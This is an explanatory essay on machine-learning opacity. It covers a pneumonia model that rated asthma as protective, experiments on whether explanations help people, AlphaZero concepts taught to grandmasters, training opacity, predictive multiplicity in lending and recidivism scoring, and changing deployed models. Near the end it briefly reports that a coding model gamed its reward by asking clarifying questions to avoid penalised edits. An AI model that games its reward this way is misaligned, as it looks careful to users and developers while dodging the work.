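In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks were the most accurate method. On one set of records, they had an 86 per cent chance of rating a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression.

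Another program on the project was less accurate than the networks but produced readable rules. According to one of them, a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about this rule. They said the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that most who had it were probably admitted at once, often to intensive care. The care worked so well that these patients died less often than the rest.

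Some invented figures show how this can happen:

| Patients | Share given intensive care | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths without it | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 90% | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |
| Without asthma | 20% | 4% | 12% | 10.4% |

For patients with asthma, the overall death rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 per cent. For the others, it is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.4 per cent. Asthma makes death more likely with or without intensive care. The overall rate for asthmatics is lower only because nearly all of them get intensive care.

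A model that predicts risk on arrival has information about asthma but not about treatment, which comes later. It will therefore rate asthmatics as the safer group. As a prediction of what happens under the hospital's existing habits, this is correct, and the model would pass a test on fresh records from the same hospital. But suppose the hospital starts to use the model to decide who needs care, and sends its "low-risk" asthmatics home. Under the old system, 65 of every 1,000 would have died. Without intensive care, the figure would be 200. (This assumes that the asthmatics who got intensive care were otherwise like those who didn't. If doctors had reserved it for the sickest, even more would die.)

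Slides by Caruana (2022) describe the original pneumonia model as correct for insurance but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they usually get, so the asthma rule is true and useful for that purpose.

Lenders can run into the same difficulty. Suppose a lender required a guarantor from anyone who had been bankrupt, and as a result these borrowers rarely defaulted. A model trained on the lender's records would predict a lower risk of default for people who had been bankrupt. If the lender relied on that prediction and stopped requiring guarantors from them, its losses would rise.

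The researchers on the pneumonia project decided not to use the neural networks on patients, although they knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as removing asthma from the data and retraining the networks. They worried that the networks might contain similar rules that nobody had spotted. Perhaps pregnant women also got unusually prompt care, and a network would recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression, which had also picked up the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that anyone could find and change.

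Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with records of 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died. They fitted an additive model with 46 features and a few terms for pairs of features, and it was slightly more accurate than a random forest on the same data. The asthma pattern reappeared. The model also predicted a lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s team had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that prompt treatment explains these two patterns as well, and would remove them from the model if further investigation confirmed it.

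The asthma case is a good argument for readable models, but the rule was counterintuitive rather than non-intuitive in the strict sense. It contradicted a firm expectation, and doctors were able to explain it within one meeting. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had linked survival to skin cancer. Doctors could not have said whether to keep or delete that rule.

### A strange rule that was sound

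The rule about frequent outpatients comes from the same paper, in which Caruana and colleagues trained a second model on 195,901 hospital patients, with 3,956 features each, to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days of going home. In this model, a few recent outpatient visits raised the risk, but a very large number lowered it. Many of the patients with so many visits were on dialysis, which brings them in once or twice a week, so staff can treat problems early.

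This has the same structure as the asthma rule, since in both cases good care makes sick people look safe. But the predictions have different uses. If a hospital used the readmission score to decide which patients to call after they went home, dialysis would continue and the low risk would still be accurate. The pneumonia model was meant to help decide who got the care that had kept asthmatics alive. An analyst who deleted every odd-looking rule would have removed a dangerous rule and a sound one. Telling them apart required knowing why each rule held and what the hospital would do with the result.

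Some patterns remain unexplained. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death rises suddenly at the ages of 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67, because it changes people's insurance and activity. They find the jump at 86 harder to explain. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it, or the jump may be an accident of the data.

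They propose training the model again on a different sample to see whether the jump comes back. This check doesn't depend on anyone's intuition, and it is good at catching patterns that arise by chance. It would not have caught the asthma rule, which was a real pattern and would have turned up in every sample from hospitals that treated asthmatics the same way.

### Can people tell a good rule from a bad one?

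The pneumonia doctors were experts considering a single rule that someone had already flagged as odd. Experiments under less favourable conditions have had more discouraging results.

In the apartment-price studies by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (four experiments, 3,800 participants in total), people who could see a model's weights were less likely to correct its worst mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom. The researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the bathrooms alone added $1,050,000 to its predicted price. Anyone who saw that weight and thought about it could have realized that the price was much too high.

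The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model to help them. People with a model guessed the prices of ordinary apartments better than people without one. But they did worse on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and those who could see the model's weights did worst. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, had similar results.

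In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model. Those who then saw the weights were better at correcting the mistakes than similar participants in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think these people may have noticed the odd layouts while making their own estimates. If that is right, a lender's auditors should write down what they expect a rule to look like before they see it.

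Seeing a model's weights also didn't make people much better at using its good predictions. On ordinary apartments, people followed a two-feature model with visible weights no more closely than an eight-feature model with hidden weights, though they would have done better by copying either model's predictions.

Several experiments from 2026 tested explanations of individual pieces of AI advice. Most such advice is correct, so an explanation can improve people's results just by making them more willing to follow the advice. To help people tell good advice from bad, the explanation has to increase their trust more when the advice is right than when it is wrong.

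*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the general increase in trust but not the difference. People followed correct advice 74.6 per cent of the time with explanations and 69.9 per cent without. They successfully overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that is not statistically significant. The paper warns against reading the overall improvement as a sign that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

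In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions, saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. They got 49.8 per cent right after seeing the answer and 48.8 per cent after the explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. The experimenters had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, so they would have done much better by copying its answers.

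A fact-checking experiment with 208 people had a somewhat more hopeful result. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of the AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty, and no explanation. People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, but the explanations made no measurable difference to how often they accepted wrong advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, describes the lack of harm as encouraging, because fluent summaries had persuaded people of false conclusions in earlier studies. The explanations in this experiment identified the relevant passages of evidence and showed how each one affected the verdict, which may have made bad reasoning easier to notice. The paper adds that a dishonest selection of evidence could be very persuasive in the same format.

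None of these experiments tested experts on a mix of sound and flawed strange rules, which is the case an auditor would most want to know about. They do show that people's sense that an explanation helped them is a poor guide to whether it did.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A rule that makes no sense today may make sense later. The clearest evidence comes from chess, where computers have been stronger than people for decades. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that human players don't have and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

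They began with the program's search. In any position, AlphaZero examines many possible sequences of moves and prefers one of them. The researchers took the preferred sequence along with a worse one, and recorded the activity in one layer of AlphaZero's neural network at each step, as a list of numbers. They then looked for a second list of numbers, v, that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

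Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred sequence, and z⁻ₜ its activity at the same step of the worse one. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. So v represents something present at least as strongly in the preferred sequence as in the worse one. Keeping the entries of v small leaves most of them at zero. For sequences that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Each v is a candidate for what the researchers call a concept.

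The researchers then discarded most of the candidates. They kept only concepts that helped another AI program learn to play similar positions, which suggested that the concepts were teachable. The concepts also had to contain information typical of AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. For each remaining concept, the researchers collected positions in which the best plan depends on it and used these as puzzles.

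In one of them, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero retreats its queen to the back row and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to recover, yet it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say such concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying them, so the grandmasters learned from examples. They tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and then were tested on new ones.

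All four players improved. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42, and from 38 to 44. These percentages fit tests of 12 or 16 puzzles, which would make the gains five, three, two and one puzzles. The experiment was small, and because all four players received the teaching, practice could account for some of the improvement. The earlier version also describes a concept that the teaching failed to convey.

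*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar test for any idea found inside a machine: people have to predict how it applies to new cases. People can pass such a test without fully understanding the idea. The applicant's engineer could predict how the pineapple rule would affect any new application and still find the rule absurd. The grandmasters seem to have got further, because their comments showed that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. The plans often used familiar principles, but combined or applied them in ways that players don't normally consider.

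Something similar has happened in Go. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human players improved after AlphaGo, a related program, beat a leading professional with moves that astonished commentators. People may have much more to learn. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but in its deeper layers this fell to between 50 and 65 per cent.

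Teaching can also fail. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tried to teach people a general strategy for choosing informative examples to learn from. They practised on electrical circuits and then took tests in two related subjects. Some had explanations written by experts, some had explanations generated with a language model, and some had to work out the strategy for themselves. The paper concludes that the generated explanations are not yet good enough to teach the strategy.

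Chess is also unusually well suited to this kind of teaching. Everything that makes a plan work is on the board, and the grandmasters already knew the rules that connect a queen's retreat to a win 20 moves later. If they doubted a move, they could test it by playing on. But the connection between buying pineapple and defaulting on a loan may depend on facts missing from the lender's records, and the lender can't replay a loan to check. Studying a thousand more pineapple buyers might make the rule feel familiar without giving anyone a reason to believe it.

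### Asking why the rule is there

If nobody can say why a rule holds, people can still ask how it got into the model. Selbst and Barocas propose that developers keep a record of how and why they built a system, and that outsiders be able to examine it. The record should cover the project's aims and constraints, the choices that followed from them, how staff use the model's output, and which options the developers rejected and why.

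A lender first has to choose what its model will predict. A model that minimises defaults will differ from one that maximises profit, and a lender that wants to reach people banks have overlooked may collect different data altogether. The lender then has to decide how to use the score. One lender might automatically reject everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50 per cent, while a small credit union might have a loan officer look at everyone between 40 and 60 per cent.

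None of these choices is visible in the finished model, and some matter more than anything that can be seen in it. For example, a predatory lender could use accurate predictions of default to find vulnerable borrowers and charge them more than their risk warranted, and anyone could condemn that without looking at the model.

Selbst and Barocas illustrate the proposal with an imaginary discrimination case. A lender's model uses social media data and declines a disproportionate number of Black applicants. The applicants' lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with repaying a loan, and the engineer can only say that the data showed a connection. If the court insisted on an intuitive link, the lender would lose at that point.

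With proper records, she could give the court reasons to weigh. She might use them to show that her team had built the model with and without the social media data, and that including it reduced the gap between Black and white applicants. In that case, a ban on strange features would have made the outcome worse for the people it was supposed to protect. Or she might show that the team had considered more sensible features that worked equally well, but found them very expensive to measure.

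Selbst and Barocas present this as a supplement to intuition and acknowledge its limits. A court might not accept cost as a good enough reason, and some models will be hard to judge even with full records. Companies may also resist publishing documents that reveal their strategy, so Selbst and Barocas consider letting them keep the records private until a lawsuit or audit requires them. Most declined applicants would then never see the records.

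It is also doubtful whether records would have exposed the asthma rule. They might have shown that the data came from patients whom doctors had already treated, but a reader would still have had to realise, as the doctors did from experience, that treatment could make a dangerous condition look safe.

The lender's records might show that the pineapple rule improved predictions in three separate years, that it didn't widen the gap between ethnic groups, and that the team tried and failed to find a more sensible replacement. These are reasonable grounds for using the rule, but they don't explain why pineapple buyers default, so if the connection disappeared next year, nobody at the lender would have expected it.

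## Why is it hard to say how training data produced a model?

Anyone at the lender can explain how the tinned pineapple rule got into the scorecard, even though nobody there knows why people who buy tinned pineapple default more often. The team compared the default rates of pineapple buyers and other borrowers in its records, and based the rule's points on the difference. An auditor with the same records could repeat the comparison and find the same difference.

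The engineer can look up one of the 5,569 parameters in the lender's neural network and find that it is 0.137. Even with all 100,000 loan records, he can't tell what in them made it 0.137 and not −0.4. This is training opacity, the inability of experts to say how the training data led to the model's parameters. It is separate from inference opacity, because somebody who could explain every score the network gives might still not know why training had produced this network and not another.

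Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, credit the idea of training opacity to Anders Søgaard but use a broader concept, "learning opacity", which covers whatever researchers don't understand about the course of training. This includes how quickly training converges, and why a network that has perfectly fitted its training data, including the errors in that data, can still predict well.

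### A single training step

The procedure itself is no mystery. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine-learning class often have to program it themselves. In the simplest version, the program takes one loan at a time and adjusts every parameter by this rule:

wᵢ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = wᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ − η × [∇L(w⁽ⁿ⁾, x, y)]ᵢ

Here wᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the value of parameter i after n steps, and w⁽ⁿ⁾ is the list of all the parameters. The loan's features are x, and its outcome is y, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's score was for this loan. The gradient, ∇L, contains one slope for each parameter. The slope for parameter i shows how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Because of the minus sign, each step moves the parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate, η, is a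 small number that someone chooses to set the step size.

The lender's original weighted sum is small enough to work through. With the usual loss for such models, the slope for the weight on missed payments is (score − y) × number of missed payments, where y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current weight is 0.4, the learning rate is 0.01, and a borrower with three missed payments defaulted. If the model gave this borrower a 20 per cent chance of default, the slope is (0.2 − 1) × 3 = −2.4, and the weight rises to 0.424. If the other weights had raised the score to 90 per cent, the slope is only −0.3, and the weight rises to 0.403.

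The same loan moves the same weight eight times as far in the first case. How much a loan contributes therefore depends on when the model trains on it and on the values of all the other parameters at that moment.

The weighted sum's loss over all the records normally has a single lowest point, and training that runs long enough gets close to it from any start and in any order. The engineer can therefore ignore the route training took and explain the weights as the ones that fit the records best. A neural network's loss has many low points, and the route determines which one training reaches. If the program goes through the 100,000 loans 20 times, it takes two million steps, each of which can change 5,569 parameters, for a total of about 11 billion small changes. The lender could store these changes on an ordinary laptop, but the engineer would have no obvious way to turn the list into an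 explanation.

### Starting values, feedback and data

Stein and Raidl compare training with complex systems in nature, such as the atmosphere or populations of predators and prey. They identify three properties that make such systems hard to understand and argue that neural networks have all three during training.

One is sensitivity to initial conditions. Their illustration is the logistic map, a formula that biologists use to calculate the size of an animal population from its size in the previous generation:

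xₙ₊₁ = r × xₙ × (1 − xₙ)

The population, x, is a fraction between 0 and 1, and r is its growth rate. With r = 4, two populations that start at 0.51 and 0.52 soon have little in common:

| Generation | Start at 0.51 | Start at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51000 | 0.52000 |
| 2 | 0.00160 | 0.00639 |
| 4 | 0.02539 | 0.09900 |
| 6 | 0.35668 | 0.91798 |
| 10 | 0.53049 | 0.99577 |

The comparison with neural networks is looser than it looks. Stein and Raidl themselves say that the strategy for choosing a network's starting values matters most, not the precise values. The strategy sets the distribution from which a program randomly draws the values.

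Their evidence comes from two older papers. In 2010, Glorot and Bengio compared strategies that drew a network's starting values from wider or narrower ranges. In networks with one common type of unit, the choice changed the error on new data by up to about 12 percentage points. With a bad range, many units started on a flat part of their curve, where the slopes are close to zero and the update rule barely changes the values. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues described a network that failed to learn with one strategy but learned with another, although the two distributions differed in a single number. Small differences can matter this much because they compound across layers. If a signal shrinks by 30 per cent at each layer, only about 0.002 per cent is left after 30 layers.

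Both papers also proposed better starting ranges, which became standard in machine-learning software. They show that a badly chosen range can ruin training, but also that researchers could work out why and prevent it. The effect of the starting range is therefore more predictable than the behavior of the logistic map. Stein and Raidl accept that their conclusion depends on what counts as a small change in strategy.

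The second property is feedback, which the missed-payments example showed. Each parameter's update depends on the whole network, and the update then changes the network that determines the next one. In nature, loops like this often prevent scientists from finding a formula for a system's later states. Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback may also be why researchers struggle to find a workable theory of how parameters develop in realistic networks. But the weighted sum has the same loop, and the theory of its training is simple. Feedback seems to make such a theory hard to find only when the loss has many low points where training could end.

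The third property is sensitivity to the training data. Some sensitivity is necessary, since a model that ignored its data would be useless, but the effects can be hard to foresee. Bengio and colleagues found in 2009 that a network learning to classify shapes did better or worse on new images depending on whether it was trained on simple shapes first, and for how long. In 2017, Koh and Liang changed one training picture so slightly that a person couldn't see the difference, and the model trained with the altered picture reversed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Retraining a system already in use can therefore change its results in unexpected ways, as Hatherley (2025) notes in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*.

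### A complete record and no forecast

Unlike weather forecasters, who can't measure the whole atmosphere exactly, the lender's data scientists can't blame any of their mistakes on measurement. They have the program, its settings and the data. If they also save the random draws, they can rerun the training and get the same network, apart from possible rounding differences.

According to Stein and Raidl, the lender's team lacks pragmatic understanding. A scientist has this if she can tell roughly how a system will behave without doing the exact calculation, and can use that knowledge to control it. To find out what would happen if the network were trained on the recent loans before the older ones, the team would probably have to try it.

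Researchers therefore learn about training mainly by experiment, which has its own weaknesses. Stein and Raidl cite a critique by Herrmann and colleagues, who say machine-learning experiments often favour the result the researchers want, concentrate too much on performance, and use poorly defined concepts. The assumptions behind the statistical tests rarely hold, and some published findings have proved impossible to reproduce. Better experiments could fix much of this, so these flaws are a weaker reason to think the opacity is permanent.

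### Is some of the opacity irreducible?

Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be unavoidable. The three properties are fundamental to how neural networks learn, so removing them would mean replacing the method. They add that trying to reduce opacity in any way other than building interpretable models "might be a pipe dream".

This is probably right about the exact path of each parameter, but people rarely need to know that. Researchers can sometimes predict or trace the coarser things people want to know. Developers of large language models, for instance, use trials with small models to forecast the average error of a much bigger one. They fit curves, called scaling laws, that relate the error to the size of the model and the amounts of data and computing. These curves don't describe any particular parameter, and they are little help in predicting how the model will treat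 a particular person.

Data attribution comes closer to the applicant's question, because it estimates how much individual training records affected a given output. The direct method is to remove a loan, retrain the network and see how her score changes. At one minute per run, testing all 100,000 loans would take about 69 days. The lender would also have to repeat many of the runs to separate the loan's effect from that of the random starting values. Faster methods estimate the change from the slopes of the loss, without retraining. They work well for weighted sums but have often been much less accurate for large networks.

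Koh and Liang's altered picture came out of research on such a method. They calculated which tiny change would have a large effect. Stein and Raidl are right that the case shows people can't foresee the consequences of training data by looking at it, but it also shows that a calculation can predict some of them.

Attribution has its own limits. If the records contain two nearly identical loans, removing just one may not change the applicant's score, even though removing both would change it a lot. A list of the 40 past loans that raised her score the most wouldn't show what those borrowers had in common with her.

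A model's predictions can also be much more stable than its parameters. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 scorecards to predict which people leaving Catalan prisons would return. The scorecards were about equally accurate on the training data but had considerably different weights. Even so, two chosen at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91 per cent of the time. Someone who couldn't explain why a weight was 3 rather than 7 could still have predicted most of the results. These models were simple, so the finding may not carry over to large networks.

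### The same applicant, a different network

Suppose the lender trains its network 100 times on the same loan records, changing only the random starting values and the order of the loans. All 100 networks misclassify about 10 per cent of loans. The applicant's score varies between 7.1 and 9.8 per cent, and 36 of the networks would approve her because they put her below the cut-off of 8 per cent. The lender happens to use one of the other 64, so a full account of why it declined her would have to include the random starting values and loan order.

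*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines predictive multiplicity as the ability of a prediction problem to admit competing models that perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions. Having many good models to choose from can help a lender find a simple one, but it makes an individual refusal harder to defend. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that if an equally accurate model would approve a loan applicant, the bank may struggle to justify using the one that doesn't.

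Competing models can conflict because they can make their mistakes on different people. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people in four groups of 25. Four linear models each get three groups right and a different group wrong, so all four are 75 per cent accurate. Any two of them conflict on 50 people, and no one gets the same prediction from all four.

The more accurate two models are, the fewer people they can conflict on. When they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so the share of people they conflict on can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If the lender's best model misclassifies 10 per cent of loans and a competitor misclassifies 11 per cent, they can conflict on at most 21 per cent of applicants.

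### How many people it affects

Researchers measure predictive multiplicity in several ways, and the results depend heavily on the measure. Marx and colleagues define *ambiguity* as the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model, and *discrepancy* as the largest share of predictions that could change if an organisation switched to a single competing model.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure *self-consistency*, the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person. They train each model on a resampled version of the data, drawn at random from the original records with repeats allowed. If B₀ of the B models predict one outcome and B₁ predict the other, a person's self-consistency is

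1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

For the loan applicant, with 36 networks on one side and 64 on the other, this gives 0.53. A value near 0.5 means the models are almost evenly split, so choosing one to make the decision is like tossing a coin.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a *conflict ratio*, the share of models in the minority. The applicant's ratio is 0.36, and the maximum is 0.5.

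Three of the studies in this table used the Florida reoffending records that ProPublica published:

| Study | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | Linear models nearly as accurate as the best one, Florida records | Ambiguity of 44%; one model only 1% less accurate than the best changes over 17% of predictions |
| Cooper and colleagues | 101 random forests on resampled Florida records | Nearly a quarter of people have a self-consistency of about 0.5 |
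| Frohnapfel and colleagues | Over 2 million small decision trees, Florida records | Ambiguity of 52% |
| Singh and Castillo | 78 scorecards, people released from Catalan prisons in 2019 | About 30% of people get conflicting predictions |

Ambiguity can make the problem look worse than it is, because it counts a person as affected even if only one model in two million gives a different result. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore suggest counting only people whose conflict ratio exceeds a threshold. Ambiguity also depends on how much worse than the best model a competing model is allowed to be. In one of their other tests, on employment data, they allowed a gap of ten percentage points, and few lenders would treat models that far apart as interchangeable.

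The figure from Cooper and colleagues is more worrying because it doesn't depend on a few outlying models. About half of the people in their test had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 18 or so of the 101 models classified each of them differently from the majority.

The lower rate in Catalonia may be partly due to the rules that Singh and Castillo imposed on their models. A worse record could never lower a person's score, and the gaps in error rates between groups had to be similarly small. These rules excluded many of the odder models that other studies would have included. Most of the conflicts involved people close to the cut-off.

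Retraining on identical records, as in the example of the 100 loan networks, probably understates the problem. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which the right answer for half the cases was a coin toss. Models trained on one fixed sample behaved too much alike to reveal many of these cases. With resampled data, 200 models were enough to find most of them. So although nobody can trace how the records led to a particular network, a lender can identify at modest cost which applicants' results depend on accidents of training.

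### What to do with a split verdict

When a lender finds that its possible models are split over an applicant, it can do as Cooper and colleagues do, combining the models' votes and withholding a prediction if self-consistency is too low. On a standard set of income data, the predictions they withheld would have been wrong about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those they made. But people have to decide the withheld cases in some other way, and there can be many of them. With random forests and a self-consistency threshold of 0.75, almost half of the people in the Florida records would get no prediction.

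Singh and Castillo prefer to give each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the competing models, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. This method was right about 71 per cent of people, compared with about 65 per cent for a typical single scorecard in the study. But it missed 31 per cent of those who went on to reoffend, up from 17 per cent. Similarly, a lender that approved every applicant accepted by at least one of its 100 networks would turn away fewer good borrowers but make more bad loans.

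Human reviewers may also absorb some of the arbitrariness. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment at a selective American university, whose admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. One model had learned from a single year of past applications and the other from that year and the one before. Their overall accuracy was similar, but they gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. (This isn't comparable with the rates in the table, because two models can differ on a ten-point scale and still agree on a yes-or-no answer.)

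The researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. When the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment can't rule out an increase of about one point, which would be substantial for applicants whose admission rate was about 4 per cent. Still, the officers clearly weren't just following the score. They also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. The lender's system has no human reader, so it declines the applicant at 8.1 per cent when it would have approved her at 7.9.

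## What do users lose when a deployed system keeps changing?

A loan officer at a credit union decides on applications with help from a scoring system that recommends a decision on each one. She can't explain how the system works, but after a year she has a good idea of when to trust it. It is reliable for people with salaried jobs but overestimates the risk of lending to the self-employed, so she reads their files closely. Then the credit union installs a new version overnight. It is more accurate overall and no longer overestimates that risk, but it underestimates the risk of lending to people who have just changed jobs. Nobody tells her, so she keeps reading the files of the self-employed closely when she should be checking those of people who have just changed jobs.

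A user who doesn't understand the model can rely on her experience with it instead, but that experience goes out of date when the model changes. Changes therefore affect ordinary users as well as experts, whose findings about one model may not hold for its replacement.

### Why not keep the old version?

The credit union could keep the old version, but it would probably become less accurate even with every parameter unchanged. The usual cause is dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Hatherley describes several ways this can happen in a hospital. New record-keeping software may format the same facts differently. The neighbourhood may become richer, so that patients arrive with different illnesses. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, prompting people who would otherwise have stayed at home to come in and ask about it. For a lender,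 inflation alone is enough to cause dataset shift, because an income of £30,000 buys less each year while the model gives it the same weight.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes monitoring software that compares incoming data with the training data and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. Staff may then investigate, retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. The threshold is hard to choose because a fixed one often works badly when conditions keep changing.

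Hatherley distinguishes three ways of organising updates:

| | Conventional | Dynamic | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Infrequent | Regular | Regular |
| Performance monitoring | Occasional | Constant | Constant |
| Collecting new training data | As needed | As needed | Constant |

Under conventional updating, the credit union would retrain its model when a user complained or an audit found a problem. Under dynamic updating, software would constantly monitor the model, but staff would still gather data and carry out each update as a separate job. Under continuous updating, the credit union would routinely train the model on every new loan outcome, to improve it as well as maintain it.

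But a system's decisions affect the data it later learns from. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a tool that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware and places them accordingly. It retrains every night on the last 30 days of records, about 750,000 job attempts, and each job it places adds a measurement to the next night's data. If it wrongly avoided one type of hardware, it would collect few of the measurements that could correct the mistake.

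A lender has a worse version of this problem, because it only sees repayments from people it lent to. Suppose its model wrongly refuses everyone who has recently moved to the country. Next year's records will then contain no repayments from them that could reveal the mistake. The lender can deal with this by approving a few low-scoring applicants at random, but it then needs to correct for how rarely such applicants are approved. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes production systems that do something similar by recording the probability of each action they take and correcting for it during learning.

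### How often do systems learn while people use them?

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), another survey, separates learning within a deployment, when the system adjusts itself as it works, from learning between deployments, when its developers analyse the data from its use and release a new version.

A locked system changes only between deployments. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) describes an example involving Microsoft's face recognition service. A website for identifying old photographs used a model that Microsoft had released in 2017. In 2023 the website added a model from 2021 and let users switch between the two, so someone who had learned how the older model behaved could keep using it.

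Periodic retraining produces a series of locked models. The hardware tool's model stays fixed until a new one replaces it the next night. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a ranking system that trains on users' actions as they come in and sends an updated model to its servers every ten minutes. That makes up to 144 versions a day, and a user could hardly tell this system from one that never stops learning.

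Customers of a hosted language model have no copy of it, and the provider decides when to change it. The company behind the coding tool Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' responses. It can release a new version as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, the company turns users' responses into rewards, uses them to adjust all the model's parameters, and tests the result before release. In a live comparison, this reduced the rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages by about 3 per cent.

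Feedback can also change a model's behaviour in a way nobody intended, as happened with Composer. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to users' code. Asking a clarifying question avoided any penalty for bad code, so the model learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The developers noticed the falling edit rate and changed the reward. A user who saw only the questions might reasonably have concluded that the model had become more careful.

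Even versions from the same training run can differ noticeably. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports on versions saved at different points in two runs. Each passed at least 14 of 19 tests, but the number passed went up and down between neighbouring versions, and the developers released the best-scoring one from each run. A provider that stopped training a little earlier or later would have given its customers a somewhat different product.

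An agent that keeps memories can change while its parameters stay fixed. Suppose a lender locks the model its agent runs on, but the agent writes itself a note that applicants from a certain firm tend to overstate their income, and consults that note when assessing later applications. An auditor can at least read the notes, but that won't reveal exactly how the model uses them.

Some researchers want to move this kind of learning into the model's parameters. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) converts a day's interactions into parameter changes while the user is away. Its agents did better than agents with an external memory, but the test covered only four days with one synthetic user. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar loop, in which users' interactions with each improved model provide the material for the next round. If these methods spread, the auditor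 will no longer have notes to read, because a lesson about one firm's employees would be stored somewhere among billions of parameters.

Constant learning is less common than the research might suggest. According to the economics survey, few cases count as evidence of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) in live use, because many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on old data. Working systems also tend to confine it to a narrow part of the decision. At the ride-hailing company DiDi, an existing method matches drivers to orders every two seconds, and the learned component only estimates some of the values that method uses. Coding and ranking systems also get unusually quick feedback, because users react within minutes or hours. A lender may wait a year to see a default, so it has much less to gain from updating every ten minutes.

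### One default, and the next applicant

A person can work through a single learning step in a very small model by hand. Suppose a lender's model measures income and debt in units of £30,000, multiplies income by 0.6 and debt by −0.4, and adds the results to get a score. Here a high score is good, because 1 stands for a repaid loan and 0 for a default. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5.

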